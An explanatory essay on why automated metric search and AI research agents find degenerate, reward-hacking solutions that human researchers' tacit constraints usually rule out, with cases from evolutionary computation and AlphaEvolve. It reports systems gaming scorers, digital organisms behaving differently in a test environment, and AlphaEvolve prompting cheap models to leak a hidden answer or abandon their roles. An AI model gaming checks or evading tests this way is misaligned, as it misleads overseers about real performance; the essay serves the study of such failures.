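# Tacit constraints that human researchers respect and automated metric search ignores

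## The argument and the terms it uses

A tacit constraint is an unwritten limit on what a researcher will try, report or accept. Machine-learning researchers compare methods by their scores on shared tests. Many worthless methods would score well, and no rule forbids submitting them, but hardly anybody does because of tacit constraints. AI systems now propose and test research methods, and it is an open question whether anything similar restrains them.

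Most of the scores are proxy metrics, which are measurable scores that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for competence, and passing a set of automatic checks for working code. Because the score and the goal differ, some solutions, called degenerate solutions, score well without serving the goal. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend.

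The general principle is Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in *Improving ratings* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) add that how much the effect matters depends on how much optimization power is applied to the proxy.

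One source of such power is automated metric search, meaning any procedure that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best without a person judging each one. Evolutionary computation, an old form, varies candidate programs at random and keeps the fittest. It has a long record of exploits. A newer form uses AI research agents, which are language models that use tools to propose methods, run experiments and report results with little supervision.

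Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The company gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum for findings, code storage and access to a remote server. Each copy started with a deliberately vague direction. It tested its ideas for training another model and sent the results to the server, which scored how well each idea had worked, normally between 0 and 1. The copies then read one another's findings and decided what to try next. People inspected the entries, but the copies could build on an idea without waiting for human approval.

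### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory wants a chatbot that does no harm. It writes 500 harmful requests, such as one for help poisoning a neighbour, and uses the percentage that the chatbot refuses as a harmlessness score. The laboratory's current model refuses 350, so it scores 70%.

A researcher spends a month on a training method that teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. The new model refuses 440 of the requests in the benchmark, which gives it a score of 88%. It still answers 97% of ordinary questions, but the benchmark contains none and this figure is not reported anywhere.

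Another method takes an afternoon. It trains the model to reply "I can't help with that" to a thousand assorted requests. The resulting model refuses all 500 harmful requests, but it also refuses harmless ones, such as a request for a soup recipe. Its score of 100% still ranks it above the model that took a month of careful work.

No researcher would submit the second method as a contribution to safety, and few would bother to run it. Three tacit constraints stand in the way:

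- A plausibility prior is a researcher's expectation, before any test, of which kinds of solution could be real, and a chatbot that refuses everything is plainly no solution to anything.
- The spirit of a benchmark is what its makers meant it to show, as against what its written rules allow, and these makers meant to find models that are safe while remaining useful.
- Reputational cost is what a researcher stands to lose in the eyes of colleagues, who would need to type only one harmless question to see what had happened.

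If a search that receives only the score replaced the researcher, it could arrive at refusing everything gradually. For example, one of the settings it can vary might be the share of training examples that end in a refusal, and it might keep whichever setting scores best in each round.

| Round | Training examples that end in a refusal | Harmful requests refused (the score) | Harmless requests answered (not measured) |
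|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 70% | 98% |
| 1 | 40% | 81% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 71% |
| 3 | 80% | 97% | 28% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each round improves on the last by the only metric the search has, and by round 2 the search has already overtaken the careful method. A person watching the runs would probably have stopped around then, after noticing that the chatbot had become tiresome to talk to. The search doesn't measure this, so it continues through small, apparently successful steps until it reaches the degenerate solution.

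The laboratory could easily repair this metric by also testing whether the model answers harmless prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* does this with one set of toxic prompts, which a model should refuse, and another of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, which it should answer. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on the first set and zero on the second. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put a check on needless refusals in place before their agents began searching for safer models. But while only people used the metric, the laboratory had little reason to think of this repair, because its researchers' good sense already kept them from pursuing models that refuse harmless prompts.

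### The argument in numbered form

The example generalizes as follows.

1. Practical metrics have degenerate solutions among their high scorers.
2. People leave most of these solutions untried because of tacit constraints.
3. Automated metric search lacks those constraints or gives them less weight.
4. Automated metric search will therefore produce failures that people rarely produce, and a metric that held up under human use may not hold up under automated use.

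In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers have to rely on proxies. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents working on these proxies to make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. They worry mainly about research that people misjudge even when they examine it closely. The numbered argument doesn't require faults to be that hard to detect, since anyone who looked at the refusal example would see the fault at once.

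### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 has to mean more than that every metric contains some error. Write G for the true worth of a candidate, M for its score, and ξ = M − G for the error. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected worth of a candidate with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²),

where σ_G² and σ_ξ² are the variances of worth and error. With equal variances, each additional point of score brings half a point of worth on average. The winner is worse than it looks, but it is still the best bet. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law and consider it unavoidable for any inexact metric. It would be a nuisance to an automated search, hardly a disaster. The refuse-everything model is closer to what they call the extremal form, in which selection pushes the metric into a region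 where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.

Which form appears depends partly on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the effect becomes strong, meaning that among the top scorers, a higher score goes with lower worth. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent and finds that the dependence between them can be crucial. In the refusal example they are far from independent, since the same change raises the score and ruins the chatbot.

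Premise 1 would therefore be doubtful if the metrics in common use turned out to have thin-tailed errors, or if people had tried hard for years to exploit them and found no degenerate solution. The most likely exceptions are goals that a metric captures almost completely. For example, a computer check of a proof measures almost exactly what is wanted if the theorem is stated correctly. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". The goal behind the refusal benchmark is fuzzy, although the benchmark looks crisp because anybody can count refusals.

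Premise 2 combines a fact with an explanation, and either could be wrong. The fact would be wrong if researchers routinely submitted degenerate solutions. The explanation would be wrong if they refrained for some other reason, most obviously that people do not try very many things. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible training recipes is degenerate, and that neither the researcher nor the program has any tacit constraints. A researcher who tries 20 recipes at random has about a 2% chance of hitting a degenerate one (1 − 0.999²⁰). A program that tries 2,000 has about an 86% chance, and one hit is enough because the program keeps the highest score. Their results would differ greatly because of the number of attempts alone. A fair test has to compare people and machines over a similar number of attempts, or give people experiments easy enough to run that they can try thousands.

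The stage at which the constraint operates also matters. Researchers may never think of the degenerate solution, or think of it and drop it, or submit it and have a reviewer reject it. If reviewers catch most of these solutions, premise 2 is wrong about what goes untried, and a laboratory could recover much of the protection by having people review its agents' output.

Premise 3 is true almost by construction for random variation and selection, because nothing in the procedure represents what a sensible solution looks like. It is less certain for language models, which may have picked up the constraints from the human writing they were trained on, including research papers and complaints about cheating. The premise would be false for language-model agents if they proposed degenerate solutions no more often than people working on the same metric with the same number of attempts.

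The words "lacks" and "gives less weight" also describe different conditions. An agent that lacks the constraint would see nothing wrong with the refuse-everything model, while one that gives it less weight would recognize the fault if asked but submit the model anyway. Writing the constraint into the instructions should help the first agent much more than the second. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports a shift from systems that stumbled on exploits to models that reason about how their graders work, so the distinction matters in practice.

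Anthropic raises the related possibility that a large volume of cheap experiments could make up for a lack of "research taste", the intuitive sense of which ideas might work. Volume can replace taste in finding results that score well. But taste also leads a researcher to distrust some of those results, and running more experiments on the same metric doesn't help identify which ones to distrust.

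Premise 4, the conclusion, could be false even if the other three are true. A search might stay so close to the published literature that it never reaches the degenerate region. Or the laboratory might catch the failures before they do any damage by using a good held-out test, meaning data or tasks kept from the searcher and used only to check the final result.

Another, weaker outcome would support only half of the conclusion. An exploit is familiar if human researchers are known to produce it, such as rerunning an experiment until the score comes out high, and unfamiliar otherwise. If agents produced only familiar exploits, but many more of them, the existing defences would be the right ones and would only need to work at a larger scale. The claim about failures that people rarely produce would hold only if agents produced unfamiliar exploits, or at least exploits that researchers know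 about but almost never use.

The claim about metrics depends on how strongly a good track record supports a metric. Suppose 200 teams have used the refusal benchmark over five years and none has submitted a model that refuses everything. If premise 2 is right, this record is mostly evidence about the teams, who never tested the benchmark at the point where it breaks, though the laboratory might take it as evidence that the benchmark is sound. It would be better evidence of soundness if some of the teams had tried to break the benchmark and failed.

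## What evolutionary computation's record of exploits shows

Evolutionary computation is the clearest example of a search with no tacit constraints. Researchers have used it for decades to design robot controllers, lenses and computer programs, and it has repeatedly produced degenerate solutions that nobody had thought to forbid. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects accounts of such results from the people who ran the experiments. A first version appeared in 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020.

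### How the loop works

An evolutionary algorithm needs candidates in a form that a program can copy and alter. For a walking robot, a candidate might be a list of 50 numbers that set when and how hard each motor turns. The algorithm starts with a population of such lists and repeats three steps:

1. It makes new candidates by copying old ones and changing the copies at random, for example by nudging a few numbers or by joining half of one list to half of another.
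2. It runs each new candidate and computes its fitness function, the score that decides which candidates survive. For the robot, this could be the distance it travels before it falls.
3. It keeps the high scorers as parents of the next generation and discards most of the rest.

The experimenter's purpose affects the search only at the second step, and only through a numerical score. Selection treats two candidates with the same score the same way, however different they would look to a person. If the score is distance covered, a robot three metres tall that topples forward scores about as well as one that walks three metres.

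What random changes lead to depends heavily on how common each kind of solution is among the possible candidates. Suppose that a random candidate is a high-scoring solution of the intended kind with probability p_i, and a high-scoring degenerate solution with probability p_d. The first high scorer to turn up is then degenerate with probability

p_d / (p_d + p_i).

If degenerate solutions are nine times as common as intended ones, this comes to 90%. The formula is only a rough guide, because real searches improve candidates gradually, but Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw the same effect when they evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each light sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers by small corrections. Many of the evolved robots instead reached the light by spinning in eccentric loops. Watson and Ficici worked out that spinning took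 up an extremely large part of the space of possible settings, while the textbook design needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny part.

Spinning was a legitimate way to reach the light, but degenerate solutions can be common for the same reason. Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole in the score is often easier to reach than the behaviour the experimenter wanted. Falling over, for example, requires none of the coordination that walking does.

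### Exploits of the measure

Lehman and colleagues group their anecdotes by the kind of surprise. For the argument about tacit constraints, grouping them by which part of the test failed is more useful. The failure could be in the quantity the experimenters chose to measure, the simulated world in which the candidates ran, or the procedure that ran them and recorded their scores.

The best-known example of a flawed fitness measure comes from Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures built of connected blocks. Sims wanted the creatures to walk, crawl or slither, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Early populations evolved to be tall and rigid. They gained speed by falling over at the start of the test, and some added a somersault to travel further. The fault was easy to see in the animation, and Sims removed it by giving each creature time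 to settle before scoring began.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which a motionless tower can't raise. The new score allowed a different exploit, and some scores rose almost tenfold. The creatures responsible had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

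A geological case is more directly relevant to how humans use metrics, because its fitness function was a standard criterion in geology. Marc Schoenauer and collaborators wanted to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and the criterion was based on how well the waves line up. The search produced layouts with very high scores, and the experimenters were delighted until an expert looked at them. The layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which the expert said could not be accepted as a solution by "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

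Geologists already relied on this criterion before Schoenauer's team used it in the experiment, presumably because they only ever applied it to layouts that looked like real geology. Of all the anecdotes, this one most closely matches the claim that a metric can work when people use it but fail in automated use. Lehman and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that experts don't write rules against some solutions because the solutions are too ridiculous for them to think of ruling out.

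### Exploits of the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the equipment that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The aim was a quick but gentle stop, so the score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

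Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. This was suspicious. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so attention turned to the simulator. The controllers were applying enormous forces, and any value too large for the memory the simulator used to store force rolled over to zero. A force that would have wrecked the aircraft could therefore be scored as zero. The goal and the measure were both reasonable, and the immediate fault was in the software, so Lehman and colleagues classify the case as "unintended debugging".

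William Punch had the same problem when he worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model. The next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Another exploit went generally unnoticed through decades of human play. A team at the University of Freiburg applied an evolutionary algorithm to the Atari version of the arcade game Q*bert, and it found a sequence of moves that finishes the first level without starting the second. The platforms then blink, and the score climbs for as long as play continues. This raised the best score for a game-playing program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not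 known of the bug, though some player may have found it without telling anybody.

### Exploits of the evaluation procedure

In automated program repair, a search edits a faulty program until it works. One such experiment scored each candidate by how far its output differed from the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but when the researchers read them, they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran. The scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing, so the other candidates scored perfectly too.

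Charles Ofria's experiment is stranger, because it deleted organisms for performing well in its test. Ofria worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. They have no explicit fitness function, but those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Organisms that perform certain computing tasks run faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and gains in copying speed would have confounded the result. He therefore had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent.

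Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had acquired mutations that stopped them copying when those inputs appeared, so the test did not detect how quickly they copied elsewhere. No organism needed to understand that it was being tested, because the system deleted the fast mutants that copied quickly in the test, and the descendants of the others took over.

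Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but organisms appeared that performed the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

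The collection contains many shorter cases, and the same sorting fits them.

| Part exploited | What the experimenters wanted | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A sorting program whose output is never out of order | A program that always returns an empty list |
| Measure | A lens system that meets an optical specification | A system with one lens more than 20 metres thick |
| Simulator | Creatures that swim fast | Creatures that twitch small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulated physics push them along |
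| Evaluation procedure | Networks that learn which items are poisonous | Networks that ignore the items and eat every second one, because food and poison always alternated |
| Evaluation procedure | A program that plays five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A player whose first move is so far away that its opponents run out of memory and crash |

People noticed these exploits when a score was too good or came too soon, as with Feldt's aircraft, when somebody watched the creatures move, or when an expert looked at the rocks. The researchers applied their sense of what a real solution looks like only after the search had finished. That was soon enough in these cases because the faults were obvious on inspection. This counts in favour of human review as a defence, although nobody can tell from a collection of caught exploits how many were missed.

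### What a set of anecdotes can support

Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the 32 are unexpectedly good designs rather than exploits. Nobody knows how many evolutionary experiments the contributors or the whole field had run, so the collection can't show whether exploits are common enough to be a concern.

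The collection probably overstates how outlandish a typical exploit is, because people remember and submit the funny stories. Exploits are also underreported, because researchers usually treated them as bugs. They fixed the bug, reran the experiment and published the run that worked, since journals expect an account of the final experiment, not of earlier attempts. Lehman and colleagues say that such exploits are common knowledge among experienced practitioners but almost absent from the literature. They believe that the field's most common surprise is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected. They know the field well, but they offer no count and suggest a survey of practitioners as future work.

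Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, has kept a public list of specification gaming since 2018, including examples from other kinds of machine learning. Anyone can submit a case. The list shows that exploits occur in a wider range of systems, but because the cases are volunteered, it can't be used to estimate how often they occur either.

The anecdotes are still good evidence for premise 1, that practical metrics have degenerate solutions among their high scorers. A single verified case shows that a particular fitness function has such a solution. The functions included a standard geological criterion and a well-tested physical model, so they were not careless choices, and the experimenters had every reason to want their experiments to work.

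The collection gives less support to premise 2, about what people leave untried, because it has no comparison group of people who tried to maximize the same scores by hand. In some cases the comparison hardly seems necessary, since no optical engineer would propose a lens 20 metres thick. In others, people might well do the same thing as the search. A student who wanted to win a programming contest could think of crashing the opponents' programs, and a player who found the Q*bert bug would probably exploit it.

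The number of attempts in an evolutionary run could explain some of these exploits. But Feldt's search found the overflow almost at once, just by trying forces so large that an engineer would have ruled them out before starting.

### From random changes to a language model's proposals

An AI research agent gets its ideas from a language model, which draws on an enormous amount of human writing instead of altering ideas at random. In the earlier formula, this could make p_d much smaller relative to p_i, since people write far more about robots that walk than about robots that topple. The record of random evolution might therefore be weak evidence about such agents.

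Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a useful test because it keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces random variation with a language model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematical problems. The system keeps a population of computer programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, along with advice from the user. The model writes modified versions. A fixed piece of code, the verifier, then runs each new program and scores the mathematical object it produces. The next round builds on the high-scoring programs.

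The language model does bring knowledge that random mutation lacks. On one classical problem, where the best function is known to be a Gaussian, or bell curve, AlphaEvolve proposed a Gaussian immediately or after one or two rounds. A conventional optimizer would have produced a list of numbers approximating the curve without identifying it. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of proposals from its language model, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions.

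Yet Georgiev and colleagues also report what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. The first problem they attempted was an example. It asks for a function f that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

score(f) = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

The numerator measures how much f overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by t, at whichever shift gives the least overlap. The denominator is the square of the area under f. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

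A computer can't evaluate these integrals exactly for an arbitrary function, so it estimates the area from the function's values at a limited number of points. The estimate misses any tall, narrow spikes between those points, and underestimating the denominator can inflate the score. According to Georgiev and colleagues, when AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score. They would now restrict the search to step functions with fixed step sizes, which can't contain such narrow spikes.

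Much as in the aircraft case, a reasonable measure failed because the calculation behind it was reliable only for ordinary inputs, and the search moved to unusual ones. But here the candidates came from a language model that had presumably read a great deal about numerical integration.

A second case shows that a verifier can be wrong even when all its calculations are right. The problem was to find the smallest possible density of triangles, for each density of edges, in a network of nodes joined by edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangle density against edge density. The verifier joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line there passes through combinations of densities that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points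 where the lines cut off as much as possible, and got a smaller area than the proven optimum. The mathematicians replaced the straight lines with boundaries they could prove never dip below the true curve, and the search then converged on the correct answer.

This second case is weaker evidence about language models than it looks. To make the task harder, Georgiev and colleagues did not tell AlphaEvolve what the problem was. They asked only for 100 lists of numbers that scored well. A human mathematician given the same instructions could not have respected the purpose of the exercise either, and might have produced the same lists.

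### Exploits that need human language

Two more experiments led to exploits that random mutation would almost never produce. In both, the evolving programs could query other language models. Georgiev and colleagues used very cheap models for this because each evaluation took dozens or hundreds of calls.

The first was a guessing game. A program earned a reward for identifying a hidden mathematical function. It could put simple questions to a model that knew the function but had instructions never to reveal it completely, and each question carried a penalty. AlphaEvolve began with sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later it found phrasings that made the model repeat the function in its reply, and the best programs were then the ones that extracted the answer fastest. Georgiev and colleagues prevented this by limiting replies to yes or no.

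The second was a logic puzzle about three guards and three doors, with cheap models playing the guards. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it won only $83 on average because the complicated questions confused the guards. The search first tried clearer wording, which raised the average to $94. It then tried questions designed to make the guards abandon their assigned roles, and these eventually won the full $110. The language model's written reasoning had described this as attacking the simulation rather than playing by the puzzle's rules.

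Random changes to a string of letters would be very unlikely to produce a persuasive English sentence. The language model could write one because people have written about how to manipulate such systems, so its training taught it exploits along with whatever restraint it may have taught. The explicit remark about the rules suggests that the model had some grasp of the puzzle's purpose. In this search, that grasp didn't prevent the exploit, though whether language models generally absorb human constraints is a separate question.

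### How much restraint a proposer would need

The AlphaEvolve evidence has some of the same gaps as the older anecdotes. Georgiev and colleagues describe several exploits but don't count how often they occurred. They do share results on every problem they tried, including failures, so their account is less selective than a collection of favourite stories. Such openness seems unusual. Tao, one of the four mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that current models are having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

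A count of exploits would be hard to interpret because the mathematicians began blocking some in advance. When they searched for a polygon with certain equal distances, they penalized short sides so that AlphaEvolve could not score well by crowding corners together. When they searched for cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube, because AlphaEvolve might otherwise have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors. Even so, Tao's blog post about the project, *math discovery at scale* (2025), describes AlphaEvolve as extremely good at finding exploits in the verification code.

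Even a language model with extensive human knowledge and a strong tendency to propose sensible solutions can end up with an exploit when the search is long and the verifier is weak. This is partly because one success is enough for selection, as with the randomly chosen training recipes in the earlier calculation. For a search of 2,000 proposals to have no more than a 5% chance of containing an exploit that beats every honest solution, the model would have to propose such an exploit less than once in about 39,000 attempts.

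AlphaEvolve's usual method weakens the restraint further. In most of the experiments, the language model wrote programs to search for mathematical objects instead of proposing the objects itself. Each program had a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, in which it could try millions of candidates. Even if the language model writes a sensible search program, that program has no more information about what the score is for than an older evolutionary algorithm does.

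The calculation also treats the proposals as independent, which probably makes it too optimistic. AlphaEvolve gives the language model the better-scoring programs found so far and asks for variations on them. Once those programs include a partial exploit, the model can build on it, so further exploits become more likely with each round.

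## Plausibility priors and the solutions nobody thinks to try

A researcher's plausibility prior limits what they propose before an experiment, and afterwards it makes them more suspicious of results that look too good.

A system can screen out implausible proposals without checking for implausible results, or the reverse. In Feldt's aircraft experiment, the algorithm would propose anything, but a person distrusted the results. An AI research agent might propose only sensible methods but accept whatever score comes back.

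### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that much of scientists' judgement can't be put into rules. Polanyi's books *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) develop this idea of tacit knowledge, summarized as "We can know more than we can tell." Recognizing a face is a standard example. People rely on the details of a face while attending to whose face it is, and afterwards they can't list the details. In an article on tacit knowing, Polanyi writes that we can generally say what we attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of what we merely rely on.

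The expert who rejected Schoenauer's rock layouts on sight probably judged them this way. Such judgement is hard to build into a metric, and some of it may never appear in the texts that language models learn from.

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) describes plausibility as the first test of scientific merit. Scientists find it hard even to start an inquiry that their colleagues consider unsound. Few laboratories at the time, for example, would have accepted a student of extrasensory perception. Scientists also dismiss results they find implausible. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none of them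 believed it or thought it worth repeating.

Polanyi thought they had missed nothing, though he admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work. Simple arithmetic shows why their reaction could be reasonable. Suppose one experiment in 1,000 produces a startling result that is real, and one in 100 produces the same result through a hidden mistake. A startling result is then ten times as likely to come from a mistake as to be real, even if nobody can find the mistake. The researcher has to estimate both rates from experience, because neither can be read from the score.

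In people, finding problems and judging plausibility tend to go together because both draw on the same knowledge. The Polanyi scholar Stefania Ruzsits Jha explains that scientists find their problems through a shared framework, which also guides their judgement of which theories are plausible.

### Taking the cues out of a video game

A video game experiment gives some idea of how much prior knowledge narrows a search. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a small game in which a figure must fetch a key and carry it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then changed how things looked but kept the layout, rules and shortest route the same. They recruited 120 new players online for each version. The players knew they should finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

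| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, most of them dummies | 7.7 | 20.2 |
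| All cues about objects hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

The players' routes also changed. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did when plain blocks replaced the objects. With all the cues hidden, people moved almost at random and visited nine times as many different game states. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and the 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

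To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a learning algorithm that started with no knowledge of keys or ladders. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player made no significant difference to it. Making similar things look different was the only change that slowed it down, by a factor of nearly two. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the type of neural network they used, which has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike.

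On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with the cues removed. The algorithm needed about 4 million either way. Part of the gap between people and the algorithm reflects how slowly the algorithm learned from each attempt, but the increase among people comes from the lost cues.

The experiment shows that players who see familiar cues never try most of the available moves, and start trying them once the cues disappear. These players were using knowledge of everyday objects, which most people acquire as small children. A researcher's sense that a chatbot should sometimes answer questions is a different sort of knowledge, and the experiment doesn't measure how strongly that sense restricts research.

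### Weak priors and large searches

The earlier calculation with training recipes generalizes to a simple model that separates the strength of the prior from the size of the search. If each of n independent attempts has probability q of producing a degenerate solution that beats every honest candidate, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose a proposer with a strong prior finds such a solution once in 2,000 attempts (q = 0.0005), and one with a weak prior finds one once in 100 (q = 0.01). Each could run a small project of 50 attempts or a large search of 1,600.

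| | 50 attempts | 1,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior (q = 0.0005) | about 2.5% | about 55% |
| Weak prior (q = 0.01) | about 39% | almost 100% |

A weaker prior or a larger search is enough on its own to make exploits common. If the strong prior is the human one, an agent with fully human priors would still find an exploit in more than half of its large searches, a higher rate than the careless proposer's in a small project. Laboratories would therefore see many more exploits even if Premise 3 of the argument, that automated search lacks human constraints or gives them less weight, were false.

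Searches of this size are already easy to run. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model, and in two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026). According to VentureBeat, the agent changes the training code, trains for about five minutes, keeps the change if the model's error falls and otherwise reverses it. At that pace, 1,600 attempts would take less than five days. The 20 changes also sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, so at least some of them were real improvements, even though a large search raises the chance of an exploit.

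The comparison in Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude was similarly lopsided. Two human researchers spent seven days on four existing methods, while the copies worked a combined 800 hours, according to Anthropic.

Best-of-n sampling isolates the effect of search size. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring answer. Because the same model writes every answer, its priors don't change as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with a scorer that was accurate except among its highest scores. As n increased, the true quality of the chosen answer eventually fell. The experimenters had deliberately put the errors there, so this result alone can't show how often real scorers have the problem. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance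 in best-of-n sampling commonly rises and then falls as n grows.

So far the model covers only what the searcher proposes. Let s be the share of exploits that a reviewer recognizes and rejects. Each attempt then has a q(1 − s) chance of producing an exploit that goes unnoticed. If s is 90%, the risk in the large search falls from 55% to about 8% with the strong prior, but only to about 80% with the weak one. These figures assume that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every exploit. If the reviewer can't recognize one particular kind, the search can keep producing that kind until one is selected.

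### Quantilizers

One way to limit the damage is to keep the search close to what people would propose. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, devised a formal version of this idea called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction f. For example, a laboratory would be using a quantilizer with f = 0.1 if it collected 1,000 proposals from researchers it trusts, scored them all and picked one of the top 100 at random.

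The guarantee has a short proof, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives in a more general form. Write D(a) for the probability of proposal a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) for any harm it does that the score leaves out, where h(a) is never negative. The quantilizer removes the proposals below the cut and scales up the rest by 1/f, so that the probabilities again add up to one. No proposal can become more than 1/f times as likely as before:

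Q(a) ≤ D(a) / f.

Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all proposals gives

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/f) · Σ D(a) h(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/f times the expected harm of a random draw from the trusted distribution. With f = 0.1, the quantilizer is at most ten times as harmful, on average, as a random draw.

Suppose the trusted researchers have the strong prior from the table, so that one in 2,000 of their proposals is degenerate. The quantilizer then picks a degenerate proposal at most 0.5% of the time, however many proposals are collected. Among 16,000 proposals, about eight would be degenerate. All of them would score high enough to reach the top tenth, but the quantilizer would choose at random from the roughly 1,600 proposals in that group. A search that kept the highest scorer would almost certainly choose one of the eight.

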